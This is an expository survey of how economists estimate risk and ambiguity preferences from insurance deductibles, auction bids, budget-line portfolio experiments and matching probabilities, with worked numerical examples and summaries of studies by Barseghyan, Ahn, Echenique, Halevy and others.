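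Barseghyan and colleagues don't observe what households would pay, so they estimate the model from how choices vary with premiums and claim probabilities, with a random error in utility. When they assume that households use the correct probabilities, the estimated coefficient is 0.0129. A CARA person with this coefficient would refuse a coin toss that risks $54, however large the prize. When they allow distorted probabilities, the coefficient falls to between 0.0005 and 0.0006, and the loss at which the person would refuse any such coin toss rises to more than $1,000. In this version, households act as if a 2 percent chance of a claim were 8 percent, a 5 percent chance 11 percent, and a 10 percent chance 16 percent.

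The probability distortions are similar across Barseghyan and colleagues' versions of the model, but the estimated curvature varies widely. The curvature coefficient averages about 0.0015 when the model allows for unobserved differences in preferences between households, but is about 0.00001 under CRRA with average wealth set at $33,000. The data are therefore much better evidence that households overweight small risks than of any particular amount of curvature. However, households may simply overestimate their chance of a claim, which would have the same effect on these choices.

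The explanation matters for predicting what people would do if the options changed. *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone with CARA utility who faces a 5 percent chance of losing $10,000 and would pay $1,500 for full insurance. If they use the correct probability, they would pay about $1,337 for a policy with a $2,500 deductible. If they give the loss a weight of 10 percent, their utility curve must be straighter to explain the same $1,500, and they would pay only about $1,224 for the policy with the deductible.

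Researchers may be able to avoid assumptions about beliefs if the available policies vary enough. *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus* (Starc, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) shows how to separate risk from risk preferences using only choices between insurance plans, without claims data and without assuming that people's expectations are correct.

### Three choices by the same household

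Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, return to the 4,170 households without assuming how preferences vary between them. Their main assumption, stability, is that each household applies the same utility curve and the same distortion of probabilities to all three types of cover. They also assume that each household makes its three choices separately and has CARA utility.

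Each choice of deductible implies a range for the weight a household puts on a claim. Raising the collision deductible from $500 to $1,000 saved $41 on average, and lowering it to $250 cost $54. If utility is linear, a household that chose $500 at these prices gives a collision claim a weight between 41/500 and 54/250. The table shows this range for all three types of cover, and $500 was the most common choice in each.

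| Type of cover | Average claim probability | Weight implied by choosing $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Car, collision | 6.9% | 8.2% to 21.6% |
| Car, other damage | 2.1% | 4.6% to 12.0% |
| Home | 8.4% | 14.8% to 22.4% |

A household with linear utility that adds eight percentage points to every probability would make all three choices, and so would one that uses the correct probabilities and has a CARA coefficient of 0.0015. Even three choices by the same household may therefore not distinguish risk aversion from overestimated probabilities.

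No reasonable version of the model can explain the choices of 541 households. Nearly all of them chose a $200 collision deductible, although lowering it from $250 to $200 cost as much as lowering it from $200 to $100. Anyone willing to pay for the first reduction should also have paid for the second, which was twice as large. The next table covers the other 3,629 households.

| Model | Households it can explain |
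|---|---|
| Linear utility, correct probabilities | 3% |
| CARA, correct probabilities | 40% |
| Linear utility, same amount added to every probability | 47% |
| CARA, same amount added to every probability | 62% |
| Linear utility, any increasing distortion | 80% |
| CARA, any increasing distortion | 85% |

Barseghyan and colleagues calculate that the choices of 45 percent of these households can be explained only with distorted probabilities, and those of fewer than 5 percent only with curved utility. But this comparison favours distortions, because the distortion can be any increasing function while utility has only one parameter. If the distortion also has one parameter, the gap narrows to 47 percent for distortion and 40 percent for CARA.

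A utility curve that only has to be concave might also explain more households' choices than CARA does. Under CARA, the steepness of the curve at a loss of $375 determines its steepness at $750, whereas concavity requires only that the curve be at least as steep at the larger loss. Barseghyan and colleagues found very similar results with CRRA, but the CRRA and CARA curves are nearly the same over losses of up to $1,000 for people with ordinary wealth. Their results therefore don't show how many households' choices would require distorted probabilities to explain if we assumed only concavity.

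### Why bids don't reveal risk aversion

In a first-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. A higher bid improves the chance of winning but leaves a smaller gain. Risk-averse bidders accept a smaller gain for a better chance of winning, so a high bid may mean that the bidder is risk averse or that they value the object highly.

Suppose there are n bidders whose private values come independently from the same distribution. Let G(b) be the share of bids below b, and g(b) the density of bids at b. A bidder with value v chooses b to maximize U(v − b) × G(b)^(n−1), where U is the utility of the gain and U(0) = 0. The best bid satisfies

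U(v − b)/U′(v − b) = G(b)/[(n − 1)g(b)].

With enough bids, a researcher can calculate the right side, R. The left side depends on v and U, which the researcher doesn't know.

For example, in auctions with two bidders and bids spread evenly between $0 and $50, R equals b. If bidders are risk neutral, the left side is v − b, so v = 2b and values are spread evenly between $0 and $100. If they have square-root utility, the left side is 2(v − b), so v = 1.5b and values are spread evenly between $0 and $75. Both assumptions fit the same bids, so more bids from such auctions could not show which is right.

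Campo, Guerre and colleagues prove in *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions with Risk Averse Bidders* (working paper 2002, published 2011) that CRRA and CARA can each explain any distribution of bids that the general model can. Assuming CRRA isn't enough to identify the coefficient of risk aversion, because a different distribution of bidders' values can make up for a different coefficient. This can't happen in a budget-line experiment, because the researcher knows what each choice pays.

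### Two ways to identify bidders' utility

Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Risk Aversion in First‐Price Auctions Under Exclusion Restrictions*, identify risk aversion without a formula for utility. Their main assumption is that the number of bidders, which affects bids, doesn't affect the distribution of values. Economists call this an exclusion restriction.

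In the example, adding a third bidder raises the highest bid from $50 to $66.67 if bidders are risk neutral, but only to $60 if they have square-root utility. To recover U without choosing between formulas, let h(R) be the gain v − b that corresponds to R. Suppose the highest bid in the three-bidder auctions is $60, where R is 30. The highest value is the same with two bidders as with three, so

50 + h(50) = 60 + h(30),

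which means that h(50) − h(30) = 10. In the two-bidder auctions, R is 30 for a bid of $30, which is higher than 60 percent of bids. The bid with the same rank in the three-bidder auctions is $36, where R is 18, so h(30) − h(18) = 6. The next steps are 3.6, 2.16 and so on, and h(0) is zero, so h(50) is their sum, 25. The highest value is therefore $75. Starting from other bids gives the rest of h, which determines U apart from its scale.

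The exclusion restriction fails if better objects attract more bidders and the researcher can't observe the objects' quality. In this example, bids would then rise more with a third bidder, making bidders look less risk averse than they are. *Identification and Estimation of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions with Unobserved Auction Heterogeneity* (2016) separates out these differences in quality by using the correlation they create among bids in the same auction. A researcher can then apply the method of Guerre and colleagues.

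Campo and colleagues don't need the number of bidders to vary. They assume a formula for utility, such as CRRA, and another formula for how one quantile of the values, in practice the highest value, depends on observed features of the object. Suppose there are two types of object, each with two bidders, and we assume that the highest value is the same for both. The highest bid is $50 for the first type, with R = 50, and $65 for the second, with R = 20. Under CRRA, the highest value must satisfy

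50 + (1 − ρ) × 50 = 65 + (1 − ρ) × 20,

so ρ is 1/2 and the highest value is $75. CARA explains the same four numbers with a coefficient of about 0.03 and a highest value of about $81. The assumption about the highest value identifies a coefficient only once the researcher has chosen the utility formula. Campo and colleagues show that dropping either assumption makes identification impossible again.

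For US Forest Service timber auctions, the method's estimates imply that bidders are fairly risk averse. The method needs a lot of data because it relies on the density of bids near the very top. In the least smooth case considered, halving the typical error takes nearly six times as many auctions, whereas an ordinary regression needs four times as many observations.

The exclusion restriction is the better choice for testing CRRA or CARA if the number of bidders is unrelated to values. Even then, the researcher learns U only over the gains that bidders could have made. In the two-bidder auctions with square-root utility, these gains go up to $25, so the researcher would still need a formula for U to predict how the same people would bid for something worth thousands of dollars.

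## Ambiguity attitudes under different assumptions about utility

Insurance data can't easily separate curved utility from distorted probabilities, and experiments with unknown probabilities have a similar problem. Someone who spreads their money almost evenly over the possible outcomes may dislike not knowing the probabilities, or may have a sharply curved utility function. What researchers assume about the shape of the utility function therefore affects how much ambiguity aversion they find.

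### Two explanations for nearly equal holdings

Suppose that asset 2 costs twice as much as asset 1, and that a person considers the two states equally likely. If they maximize subjective expected utility (SEU) with a CRRA coefficient of 10, they hold 2^(1/10), or about 1.07, times as much of asset 1 as of asset 2. On a budget line that runs from 100 tokens of asset 1 to 50 of asset 2, they buy 34.9 tokens of asset 1 and 32.6 of asset 2. The person has a definite belief and no aversion to ambiguity, but these nearly equal holdings look like an attempt to avoid depending on the unknown probabilities.

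Someone with maxmin expected utility (MEU) holds exactly equal amounts over a whole range of prices. Let their probabilities for state 1 run from π_L to π_H, and suppose they hold c of each asset. If they spend a little more on asset 1 and a little less on asset 2, state 1 becomes the better outcome, so the worst case is now the lowest probability of state 1. Each unit of money they move adds π_L u′(c)/p₁ and costs (1 − π_L)u′(c)/p₂. Moving money the other way makes π_H the worst case. Neither change is worthwhile if

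π_L/(1 − π_L) ≤ p₁/p₂ ≤ π_H/(1 − π_H).

The slope u′(c) cancels, so the range depends only on beliefs. With probabilities from 40 to 60 percent, the person holds equal amounts as long as neither asset costs more than 1.5 times as much as the other.

The next table compares this person, who also has logarithmic utility, with an SEU maximizer who has equal beliefs and a CRRA coefficient of 2.41. It gives the amount of asset 1 divided by the amount of asset 2.

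| Price of asset 2 relative to asset 1 | MEU, logarithmic utility | SEU, ρ = 2.41 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 1.78 |

At a relative price of 2, nobody could tell them apart. A researcher would need to observe choices at several prices and make an assumption about the curvature of u. Even many choices may not be enough, because a person who always holds equal amounts could have either linear utility and a very wide set of beliefs, or a single belief and an extremely curved utility function.

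### A third asset with a known probability

*Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2014) compares choices between assets with known and unknown probabilities. Its 154 subjects, students and staff at Berkeley, each divided 50 budgets between three assets, each paying out in one of three states. Subjects knew that state 2 had a probability of 1/3, but knew only that the probabilities of states 1 and 3 added up to 2/3. Someone who buys equal amounts of assets 1 and 3 therefore faces no ambiguity. Ordinary risk aversion should make people equalize their holdings of all pairs of assets to a similar degree, so an extra tendency to equalize assets 1 and 3 is evidence of ambiguity aversion.

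Subjects were slightly more likely to split their holdings almost equally between assets 1 and 3 than between the other pairs. Ahn and colleagues left out completely safe portfolios and those with almost nothing in at least one asset. In the remaining cases, one asset made up between 45 and 55 percent of the pair 32.4 percent of the time for assets 1 and 3, compared with 26.4 and 28.2 percent for the other two pairs. This comparison doesn't require a formula for utility, but it describes the whole group and doesn't measure any individual's attitude to ambiguity.

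To measure individual attitudes, Ahn and colleagues assumed CARA utility, which doesn't depend on outside wealth and allows zero holdings. Their "kinked" specification gives a portfolio the value

−(2/3)αe^(−Ax_min) − (1/3)e^(−Ax₂) − (2/3)(1 − α)e^(−Ax_max),

where x_min and x_max are the smaller and larger of the holdings in the two ambiguous states. If α is 1/2, this is SEU with equal probabilities. A higher α gives more weight to the worse of the two ambiguous outcomes, and α = 1 gives it all the weight, as in MEU when any split of the 2/3 is possible. The person holds equal amounts of assets 1 and 3 as long as neither costs more than α/(1 − α) times as much as the other.

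Several theories lead to this formula, and the meaning of α depends on the theory. A high α may reflect a strong dislike of ambiguity or a wide set of beliefs, and the choices can't separate the two.

Ahn and colleagues' "smooth" specification assumes that a person calculates expected utility for every possible probability of state 1 between 0 and 2/3, applies a second concave function to each result, and averages them. Ambiguity aversion then works much like additional curvature, and exactly equal holdings of assets 1 and 3 should almost never occur. But many subjects chose nearly equal amounts of the two over a range of prices, which favours the kinked version. The smooth version's ambiguity coefficient also depends on the units of utility, so Ahn and colleagues could compare it directly only between people with similar risk aversion.

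### How many people are ambiguity averse?

In the kinked model, Ahn and colleagues could not reject α = 1/2 at the 5 percent level for 65.6 percent of subjects. Another 24.7 percent were significantly ambiguity averse, and 9.7 percent were significantly ambiguity seeking. The median α was 0.506, which implies equal holdings only if the two prices are within about 2 percent of each other. The 90th percentile was 0.632, which implies equal holdings at price ratios up to 1.7, and no subject had an α of 1.

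These numbers change when the model also allows for pessimism, the extra weight on bad outcomes in rank-dependent utility. Pessimists tend to hold equal amounts of any two assets. With a separate coefficient for pessimism, the share of ambiguity-averse subjects fell from 24.7 to 10.4 percent, and 24.7 percent were significantly pessimistic or optimistic. Ahn and colleagues could not reject subjective expected utility for 64.3 percent of subjects.

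The estimates of risk aversion also depend on what else is in the model. Ahn and colleagues note that their risk-aversion coefficients are much lower than usual because the ambiguity coefficient captures some of the aversion to risk.

### Apparent ambiguity aversion from the wrong curve

All three specifications assume CARA, and a wrong formula for utility can make someone look ambiguity averse. In the kinked model, a person who buys more of asset 1 than of asset 3 chooses

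x₁ − x₃ = (1/A) × [ln(p₃/p₁) − ln(α/(1 − α))].

The researcher in effect fits a straight line to the observed gaps between the holdings and infers α from the price at which the gap would be zero.

Suppose an SEU maximizer with logarithmic utility considers states 1 and 3 equally likely. This person buys 20 tokens of asset 1 and 10 of asset 3 when asset 3 costs twice as much as asset 1, and could buy 40 and 10 when it costs four times as much. The gap triples from 10 to 30 tokens, while the logarithm of the relative price only doubles. The kinked CARA model fits both choices exactly, with A = 0.035 and α = 0.59, so the person looks ambiguity averse.

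If the second budget is half as large, the same person buys 20 and 5. The gap then grows only from 10 to 15. The model again fits exactly, but with α = 0.33, so the person looks ambiguity seeking although their preferences haven't changed.

With 50 random budgets, some of these errors probably cancel out. The asset with a known probability also helps, because the wrong utility curve would create similar patterns in the other pairs of assets. In the three-coefficient model, these patterns would then tend to affect the estimate of pessimism or optimism instead of the estimate of ambiguity aversion. This is a reason to trust its estimates of ambiguity aversion more than those of the two-coefficient model, and to be careful about reading its pessimism or optimism coefficient as a psychological trait.

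### Five models and a bingo blower

Hey and Pace (2014), in *The Explanatory and Predictive Power of Non Two-Stage-Probability Models of Decision Making*, created ambiguity with a bingo blower, a glass-sided box in which a fan keeps balls of three colours moving. Subjects can see the balls, so they need not suspect a trick, but they can't count them when there are many. The blower held 10 balls in one version and 40 in the other. Altogether, 129 subjects in York and Rome each made 76 decisions about how to divide tokens between two colours, or between one colour and the other two.

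Hey and Pace fitted SEU and four models of ambiguity to each subject's choices by maximum likelihood, assuming CRRA utility. One of the four takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected utility over a set of beliefs. The theory doesn't specify the shape of this set, so they had to choose one, and they acknowledge that another shape might have changed the results. A parametric study of ambiguity therefore needs a formula for beliefs as well as for utility.

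They concluded that some recent models, particularly the more theoretically sophisticated ones, do not explain or predict choices much better than simpler models. SEU did only a little worse than its generalizations on one standard measure that penalizes models for extra coefficients.

### Testing maxmin expected utility with concavity alone

Chambers and colleagues worked out what MEU implies when u is assumed only to be increasing and concave. Their test requires two states. As Echenique explains, the researcher can then tell from a person's holdings which belief is the worst case. Someone who holds more of asset 1 is worse off in state 2, so the worst belief gives state 1 its lowest probability, while for someone who holds more of asset 2 it gives state 1 its highest. With three or more states, the worst belief can also depend on the unknown utilities.

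When the holdings differ, the slope condition for MEU is

πu′(x₁) / (1 − π)u′(x₂) = p₁/p₂,

where π is π_L if x₁ is larger than x₂ and π_H if it is smaller. For equal holdings, π can be anything in between. After taking logarithms, the researcher can use linear programming, as in the test of SEU, but with two unknown beliefs instead of one.

MEU's extra belief often makes no difference. For example, the subject who chose (8, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (7, 3) at prices (1, 3) held more of asset 1 both times, so MEU applies the same belief to both choices. No single belief reconciles these choices with a concave u, so MEU fails for the same reason as SEU.

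MEU can also fail when a subject's belief seems to change depending on which state pays more. The subject who bought (1, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (10, 4) at prices (2, 1) held more of the expensive asset both times, as if the state that paid more were also the likelier one. Under MEU, beliefs can shift only towards the state that pays less.

Here is a case in which MEU does help.

| Prices | Choice |
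|---|---|
| (5, 9) | (60, 50) |
| (5, 7) | (53, 53) |
| (7, 5) | (56, 56) |
| (9, 5) | (50, 60) |

Suppose the subject maximizes SEU with equal beliefs. The subject holds 53 of each asset when one costs 1.4 times as much as the other, so the utility curve must have a corner at 53, where its slope falls by a factor of at least 1.4. The third choice requires another such corner at 56, so the slope falls by a factor of at least 1.96 in total. But the first and last choices imply that it falls by a factor of only 1.8 between 50 and 60. Unequal beliefs don't reconcile SEU with these choices, because they lower the 1.8 for one of the first and last choices and never reduce the total of 1.96. MEU explains all four choices with logarithmic utility and probabilities from 40 to 60 percent.

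A concave utility curve can have corners. If a subject holds equal amounts in the two states in every round, and the amount differs from round to round, a concave curve with a corner at each amount explains every choice, whatever the prices. So in a two-state experiment, equal holdings alone can never count against SEU under this test. A researcher who finds so many corners implausible has to assume a smoother curve, such as CRRA or CARA utility.

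Chambers and colleagues applied the test to Hey and Pace's data. They divided the decisions into six sets by which colours the subject could bet on, with 9 to 15 decisions in each. Depending on the set, only 3 to 8 percent of the 129 subjects passed. SEU is a special case of MEU, so it can't have fit more subjects. Chambers and colleagues describe the finding as preliminary.

### Bets on coloured chips and share prices

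Echenique and colleagues then designed an experiment for these tests, with 127 students at the University of California, Irvine, and an online panel of US adults. They analysed the 501 panel members who used a desktop or laptop and left out 263 who used phones or tablets, on which the task was hard to understand.

Subjects received 100 tokens in each of 20 rounds and divided them between two events. The students bet on both the colour of a chip from the bag and a simulated share price, while the panel bet only on the share price. Subjects saw a chart of the price over 300 periods and bet on whether it would rise, fall or stay within a certain range over the next 200. In half the rounds they divided their tokens between a rise and the other two outcomes, and in the rest between a fall and the other two.

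Two consecutive rounds with the same budget serve as a check on attention. In one, the first asset paid after a rise, and in the other, it paid after either a rise or little change. The second event includes the first, so anyone who maximizes SEU should buy at least as much of the asset when it pays in the second event. More than 70 percent of the students met this condition, and about 90 percent did if we allow an error of five tokens. In the panel, the figures were about 60 and 78 percent.

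The table shows the share of the 501 panel members who passed each exact test.

| Test | Passed |
|---|---|
| GARP | 44.3% |
| A necessary condition for having probabilities at all | 39.5% |
| SEU with concave u | 1.8% |
| MEU with concave u | 2.0% |

The last two rows differ by one person. Fewer than 10 percent of the students passed SEU in the bets on chips, and none did in the bets on the share price. The pass rates for MEU were the same.

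The contrast with GARP is somewhat exaggerated because Echenique and colleagues tested GARP separately on each half of the rounds, but tested SEU and MEU on all 20 rounds together, which is harder to pass. Anyone who assigns probabilities to the events and prefers better odds of more money meets the condition in the second row, whether or not they maximize expected utility. The condition is only necessary, so people who meet it may still not think in probabilities. But since far more people met it than passed SEU, many violations of SEU need not come from a lack of definite beliefs.

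MEU also fit only slightly better than SEU when mistakes were allowed. The average minimal e, the distortion of relative prices needed to make the choices fit, was 1.610 for SEU and 1.603 for MEU in the panel. An e of 1.6 means that the relative price in one round would have to change by a factor of about 2.6 compared with another. These distortions are large, even though the average CCEI was 0.97.

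The small difference between 1.610 and 1.603 is weaker evidence against ambiguity aversion than it seems. If a subject's worst violation involves choices on the same side of equality, as with (8, 2) and (7, 3), MEU can't reduce minimal e, even if it fits many of the subject's other choices better.

### The same people in Ellsberg's task

The subjects also answered three Ellsberg questions. Echenique and colleagues classified 44 percent of the students and 26 percent of the panel as strictly ambiguity averse because these subjects gave up a bonus to bet on the bag with known contents.

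These answers had little relation to the distance from SEU in the market task. Among the students, the relationship was weak and not monotonic. In the panel, people further from SEU were, if anything, less likely to be ambiguity averse in Ellsberg's task. This is probably partly because minimal e measures every kind of departure from SEU, including careless clicks. A person who is consistently averse to ambiguity can also look close to SEU, because a concave utility curve with kinks easily explains equal holdings.

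Ellsberg's task also lets subjects avoid ambiguity by switching to a bet with known odds. In the market task, no asset has a known probability, so subjects can avoid ambiguity only by equalizing the payoffs, which removes all risk as well. Students' choices clustered around equal payoffs, but this could reflect aversion to either ambiguity or risk.

### How far the two approaches disagree

Ahn and colleagues could not reject SEU for 64 percent of their subjects, while fewer than 2 percent of the US panel passed the exact test. These were different people in different experiments, but both kinds of result also appear in Hey and Pace's data from a single experiment. There, SEU did nearly as well as more general models when the analysis used assumed formulas and allowed for error, but hardly anyone passed the exact test even for MEU.

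Much of this disagreement is about how to treat mistakes. A statistical test rejects SEU only on strong evidence, which is harder to find when a person's choices are more random. An exact test rejects SEU if any inequality is violated, and random choices usually violate at least one. A careless SEU maximizer can therefore pass the statistical test and fail the exact one. Ahn and colleagues make a similar point about an experiment by Yoram Halevy, who assumed that choices contain no randomness and classified only 28 of 142 subjects as ambiguity neutral.

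Failing to reject SEU is also weak evidence for it. If a person's estimated α is 0.56 with a standard error of 0.04, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 0.64, so the person counts as ambiguity neutral. But if the true α were 0.64, this person would hold equal amounts of both assets even if one cost nearly 1.8 times as much as the other.

The results are more similar on whether models of ambiguity explain these choices much better than SEU does. Hey and Pace found modest gains at best, Ahn and colleagues found significant ambiguity aversion in about a tenth of subjects once they allowed for pessimism, and Echenique and colleagues found almost no gain from MEU. Many of the same students showed ambiguity aversion in Ellsberg's task, so these results don't imply that it is rare. The budget-line evidence shows that the best-known model of ambiguity aversion adds little to SEU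 in describing how people divide money between uncertain assets.

Researchers could compare the approaches more directly by applying an exact test to the three-asset data. Echenique and Saito extended their SEU condition to cases where only some probabilities are known, as in that experiment. But the MEU test with concave utility works only for two states, so researchers could count the people who violate SEU without being able to tell whether ambiguity aversion explains the violations.

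### Matching probabilities

Researchers who want to measure only ambiguity attitudes can avoid the utility function altogether. They offer a prize if some event happens, such as a rise in a share price, and look for the known chance of winning the same prize that the person likes equally well. This is the event's matching probability. If the prize is X and the person thinks the event E has probability P(E), SEU implies that

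m(E)u(X) + (1 − m(E))u(0) = P(E)u(X) + (1 − P(E))u(0),

so m(E) = P(E), whatever the shape of u. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016), in *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample*, proved a theorem that justifies using matching probabilities to measure ambiguity attitudes. If people distort known probabilities, this doesn't bias the measure, because it compares their treatment of ambiguous events with their treatment of known odds.

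A single matching probability doesn't separate attitudes from beliefs. Someone who is indifferent between a bet on red from Ellsberg's Urn I and a 40 percent chance of the same prize may dislike ambiguity or may think that the urn contains 40 red balls. The researcher therefore also asks about a bet on black. Under SEU, the two matching probabilities must add up to 100 percent. Under MEU, if the person's probabilities for red range from 40 to 60 percent, both matching probabilities are 40 percent, and the 20-point shortfall from 100 percent measures ambiguity aversion.

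Dimmock and colleagues also found a second component, which they call a-insensitivity. People tend to treat all uncertain events as closer to fifty-fifty than they are, and so give too much weight to unlikely ones. For example, someone might find a bet on a 10 percent event as attractive as one with a known 20 percent chance, and a bet on a 90 percent event only as attractive as one with a known 75 percent chance. This person seeks ambiguity when the odds are poor and avoids it when they are good, a pattern that would not show up in a single coefficient of ambiguity aversion.

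People with more a-insensitivity were less likely to own shares. Ambiguity aversion was linked to not owning shares only among people who considered share returns highly ambiguous. An earlier version of *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* also linked a-insensitivity to a lower chance of owning a private business. These associations don't show that ambiguity attitudes cause people to stay out of the stock market.

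Urns have the advantage that people have no reason to think one colour likelier than another. For natural events, Aurélien Baillon and co-authors found a way in 2018 to remove unknown beliefs. They divide the possibilities into three events, such as a price that rises, falls or stays about the same, and measure the matching probability of each event and each pair of events. Under SEU, the single events average 1/3 and the pairs average 2/3, whatever the person believes, because the three probabilities add up to 1. The two measures are

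ambiguity aversion = 1 − (average for pairs) − (average for single events)

a-insensitivity = 1 − 3 × [(average for pairs) − (average for single events)].

Suppose a person gives the single events 25, 35 and 20 percent and the pairs of events 55, 60 and 50 percent. The averages are 26.7 and 55 percent, so ambiguity aversion is about 0.18 and a-insensitivity is 0.15. Both would be zero under SEU. The researcher can calculate both measures without knowing which event the person considers most likely.

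### What matching probabilities leave out

The utility function cancels in SEU, MEU and rank-dependent models, but not in a smooth model like the one Ahn and colleagues estimated, where the matching probability can depend on the size of the prize. Suppose a person thinks the chance of winning is either 25 or 75 percent, with equal probability, and evaluates each expected utility v with the function −e^(−2v). If winning adds 1 unit of utility, the matching probability is 44 percent. If it adds 2 units, the matching probability is 39 percent. The person's attitude is the same in both cases, so a researcher who believes this model can't compare matching probabilities across prizes without knowing u.

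Matching probabilities also depend on careful answers. People sometimes give a higher matching probability to an event than to one that includes it, which no consistent set of beliefs can explain. Researchers usually find the matching probability through a series of choices, so it is subject to the same kinds of error as the price lists for risk aversion.

The method gives no information about the curvature of u, because the only outcomes are winning the prize and not winning it. To predict how someone would divide a budget between ambiguous assets, a researcher needs to know both their beliefs and the curvature of u. With the beliefs from 40 to 60 percent used above, we know the person holds equal amounts up to a price ratio of 1.5. At a ratio of 2, they hold 33 percent more of the cheaper asset than of the other with logarithmic utility, but only about 3 percent more with a CRRA coefficient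 of 10.

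## What a functional form costs in fit and prediction

A CRRA curve may fit a person's choices badly because the person makes mistakes, or because their preferences are consistent but don't follow the CRRA formula. *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences* (Halevy, Persitz and Zrill, 2016 working paper, published in 2018) shows how to measure the two problems separately and in the same units.

### Misfit measured in money

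Suppose we have a utility function for a subject and a bundle that the subject bought. If the function describes the subject perfectly, no cheaper bundle would have given them as much utility. If a cheaper one would have, the possible saving measures how badly the function fits. For each round k, let

vₖ = (lowest cost of reaching the chosen bundle's utility) / (cost of the chosen bundle),

with both costs at that round's prices. A value of 0.97 means that, according to the function, the subject wasted 3 percent of the budget. Varian proposed this measure in 1990. Halevy and colleagues combine the n rounds into a money metric index,

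√[(1/n) × Σ(1 − vₖ)²],

and choose the coefficients that make it as small as possible.

Inconsistency can be measured in the same way. The CCEI cuts every budget by the same fraction until the choices satisfy GARP. Varian's inconsistency index allows a different cut in each round and uses the cuts that remove all violations with the smallest total, calculated with the formula above.

Halevy and colleagues prove that this index equals the lowest money metric index that any well-behaved utility function over bundles can reach. If a function explains the choices after certain cuts to the budgets, those cuts must have removed every GARP violation. Conversely, if some cuts remove every violation, an extension of Afriat's theorem provides a function that explains the choices after those cuts. Allowing only functions from one family, such as CRRA, can't lower the index, so

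total misfit = inconsistency + extra cost of the assumed family.

The inconsistency is the same for every family. The coefficients that minimize total misfit therefore also minimize the extra cost.

We can apply this to two subjects from the earlier examples, with equally likely states and CRRA as the assumed family.

| Choices | Total misfit | Inconsistency | Extra cost of CRRA |
|---|---|---|---|
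| (8, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (7, 3) at (1, 3) | 2.6% | 0 | 2.6% |
| (2, 5) at prices (1, 2) and (5, 2) at (2, 1) | 25.0% | 17.7% | 7.3% |

The choices in the top row satisfy GARP, so all of the misfit comes from the formula. The best coefficient is about 0.80, between the 0.72 and 0.89 from the two earlier fitting methods for the same choices.

In the bottom row, the two chosen bundles offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities, but in each round the subject paid 12 for one when the other cost 9. Under any expected utility function, the subject therefore wasted at least 25 percent of the budget in both rounds, and under CRRA with a coefficient of 0.76, exactly 25 percent. But we only need to cut one of the two budgets by 25 percent to remove the GARP violation, so the formula gives an inconsistency of 0.25/√2, or 17.7 percent.

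The remaining 7.3 percent is hard to attribute to CRRA, because avoiding it would require a function that values money more in one of two equally likely states. The subject more likely made two mistakes. If we had seen only one of the two choices, the data could not have violated GARP, and the whole 25 percent would be attributed to the formula. Small mistakes often don't violate GARP, so the extra misfit attributed to a formula tends to overstate how wrong it is.

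### The Berkeley data again

Halevy and colleagues applied the index to the 47 Berkeley subjects who faced equal odds. They assumed CRRA utility with disappointment aversion, so a portfolio has the value

γu(better payoff) + (1 − γ)u(worse payoff).

This is expected utility if γ is 1/2. A lower γ means disappointment aversion, and a higher one means the person is attracted to at least some small risks.

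One subject violated GARP 114 times, but total misfit was only 5.6 percent, of which 2.9 points were inconsistency. Another subject never violated GARP, yet the best version of the model implied a waste of 13.2 percent. A researcher who kept only subjects with consistent choices would drop the first subject, even though the model describes that subject better than the second.

The inconsistency index is hard to compute, and Halevy and colleagues left out nine of the 47 subjects because they had only a rough estimate of each one's index. Among the other 38, the extra misfit from imposing the functional form was at most 5 percent for 68 percent of subjects under CRRA and 61 percent under CARA. In their own British Columbia experiment, the figures were 68 and 64 percent.

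For about three quarters of the British Columbia subjects, the extra misfit from assuming a formula made up more than 90 percent of total misfit. Halevy and colleagues conclude that the assumed formula contributes much more to misfit than inconsistency does. The formula's share is large partly because 92 of the 203 subjects had no GARP violations, so the method attributes every small slip they made to the formula.

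Comparing two formulas with the same number of coefficients avoids this problem, because the inconsistency is the same for both. CRRA fitted better than CARA for 38 of the 47 Berkeley subjects and 145 of the 203 in British Columbia. The British Columbia experiment suits this comparison well because it offered each of 11 price ratios at two budget levels, and the two formulas imply different changes in holdings when the budget changes.

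The evidence against expected utility is weaker. Halevy and colleagues tended to reject it for a subject if dropping disappointment aversion raised the extra cost by more than a tenth. With CRRA, the increase was smaller than that for 41 percent of the British Columbia subjects and 32 percent of the Berkeley subjects in this comparison. But if the extra cost is 2 percent of the budget, a tenth of it is only 0.2 percent of the budget. Adding a coefficient also lets a model fit random mistakes a little better, and this test doesn't adjust for that.

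### Two ways to fit the same formula

Researchers more often fit such models by least squares, which chooses the coefficients that bring the predicted bundles closest to the chosen ones. Its estimates can differ a lot from those of the money metric index. In the Berkeley data, least squares gave 11 subjects a γ above 0.91 or below 0.30, while the money metric index gave only one subject a value that extreme.

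Halevy and colleagues used the nine extra questions in the British Columbia experiment to find out which method describes people better. As soon as a subject finished the budget lines, a computer fitted the model both ways and created questions for which the two fits predicted different choices. *Parametric Recovery Methods* (Halevy and Zrill, 2016) describes the same approach.

Suppose one method estimates a subject's utility as logarithmic and the other as square-root. An even chance of 30 or 60 tokens is then worth 42.4 tokens to the subject under the first estimate and 43.7 under the second. The computer offers a choice between this gamble and a sure 43.1 tokens, so the square-root estimate predicts that the subject will take the gamble, while the logarithmic estimate predicts the sure amount. When either estimate gave extra weight to the better outcome, the computer instead offered the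 gamble's expected value as the sure amount.

| Subjects | Number | Choices that the money metric fit predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All | 203 | 54.0% |
| Neither fit has γ above 1/2 | 150 | 52.3% |
| At least one fit has γ above 1/2 | 53 | 58.7% |
| Both fits have γ above 1/2 | 29 | 62.5% |

The 29 subjects in the last row are among the 53 in the row above. Least squares predicted all the remaining choices, so 50 percent would mean that the methods were equally good. The figures are low because the computer picked only questions on which the methods disagreed, and they don't measure how well either method would predict ordinary choices.

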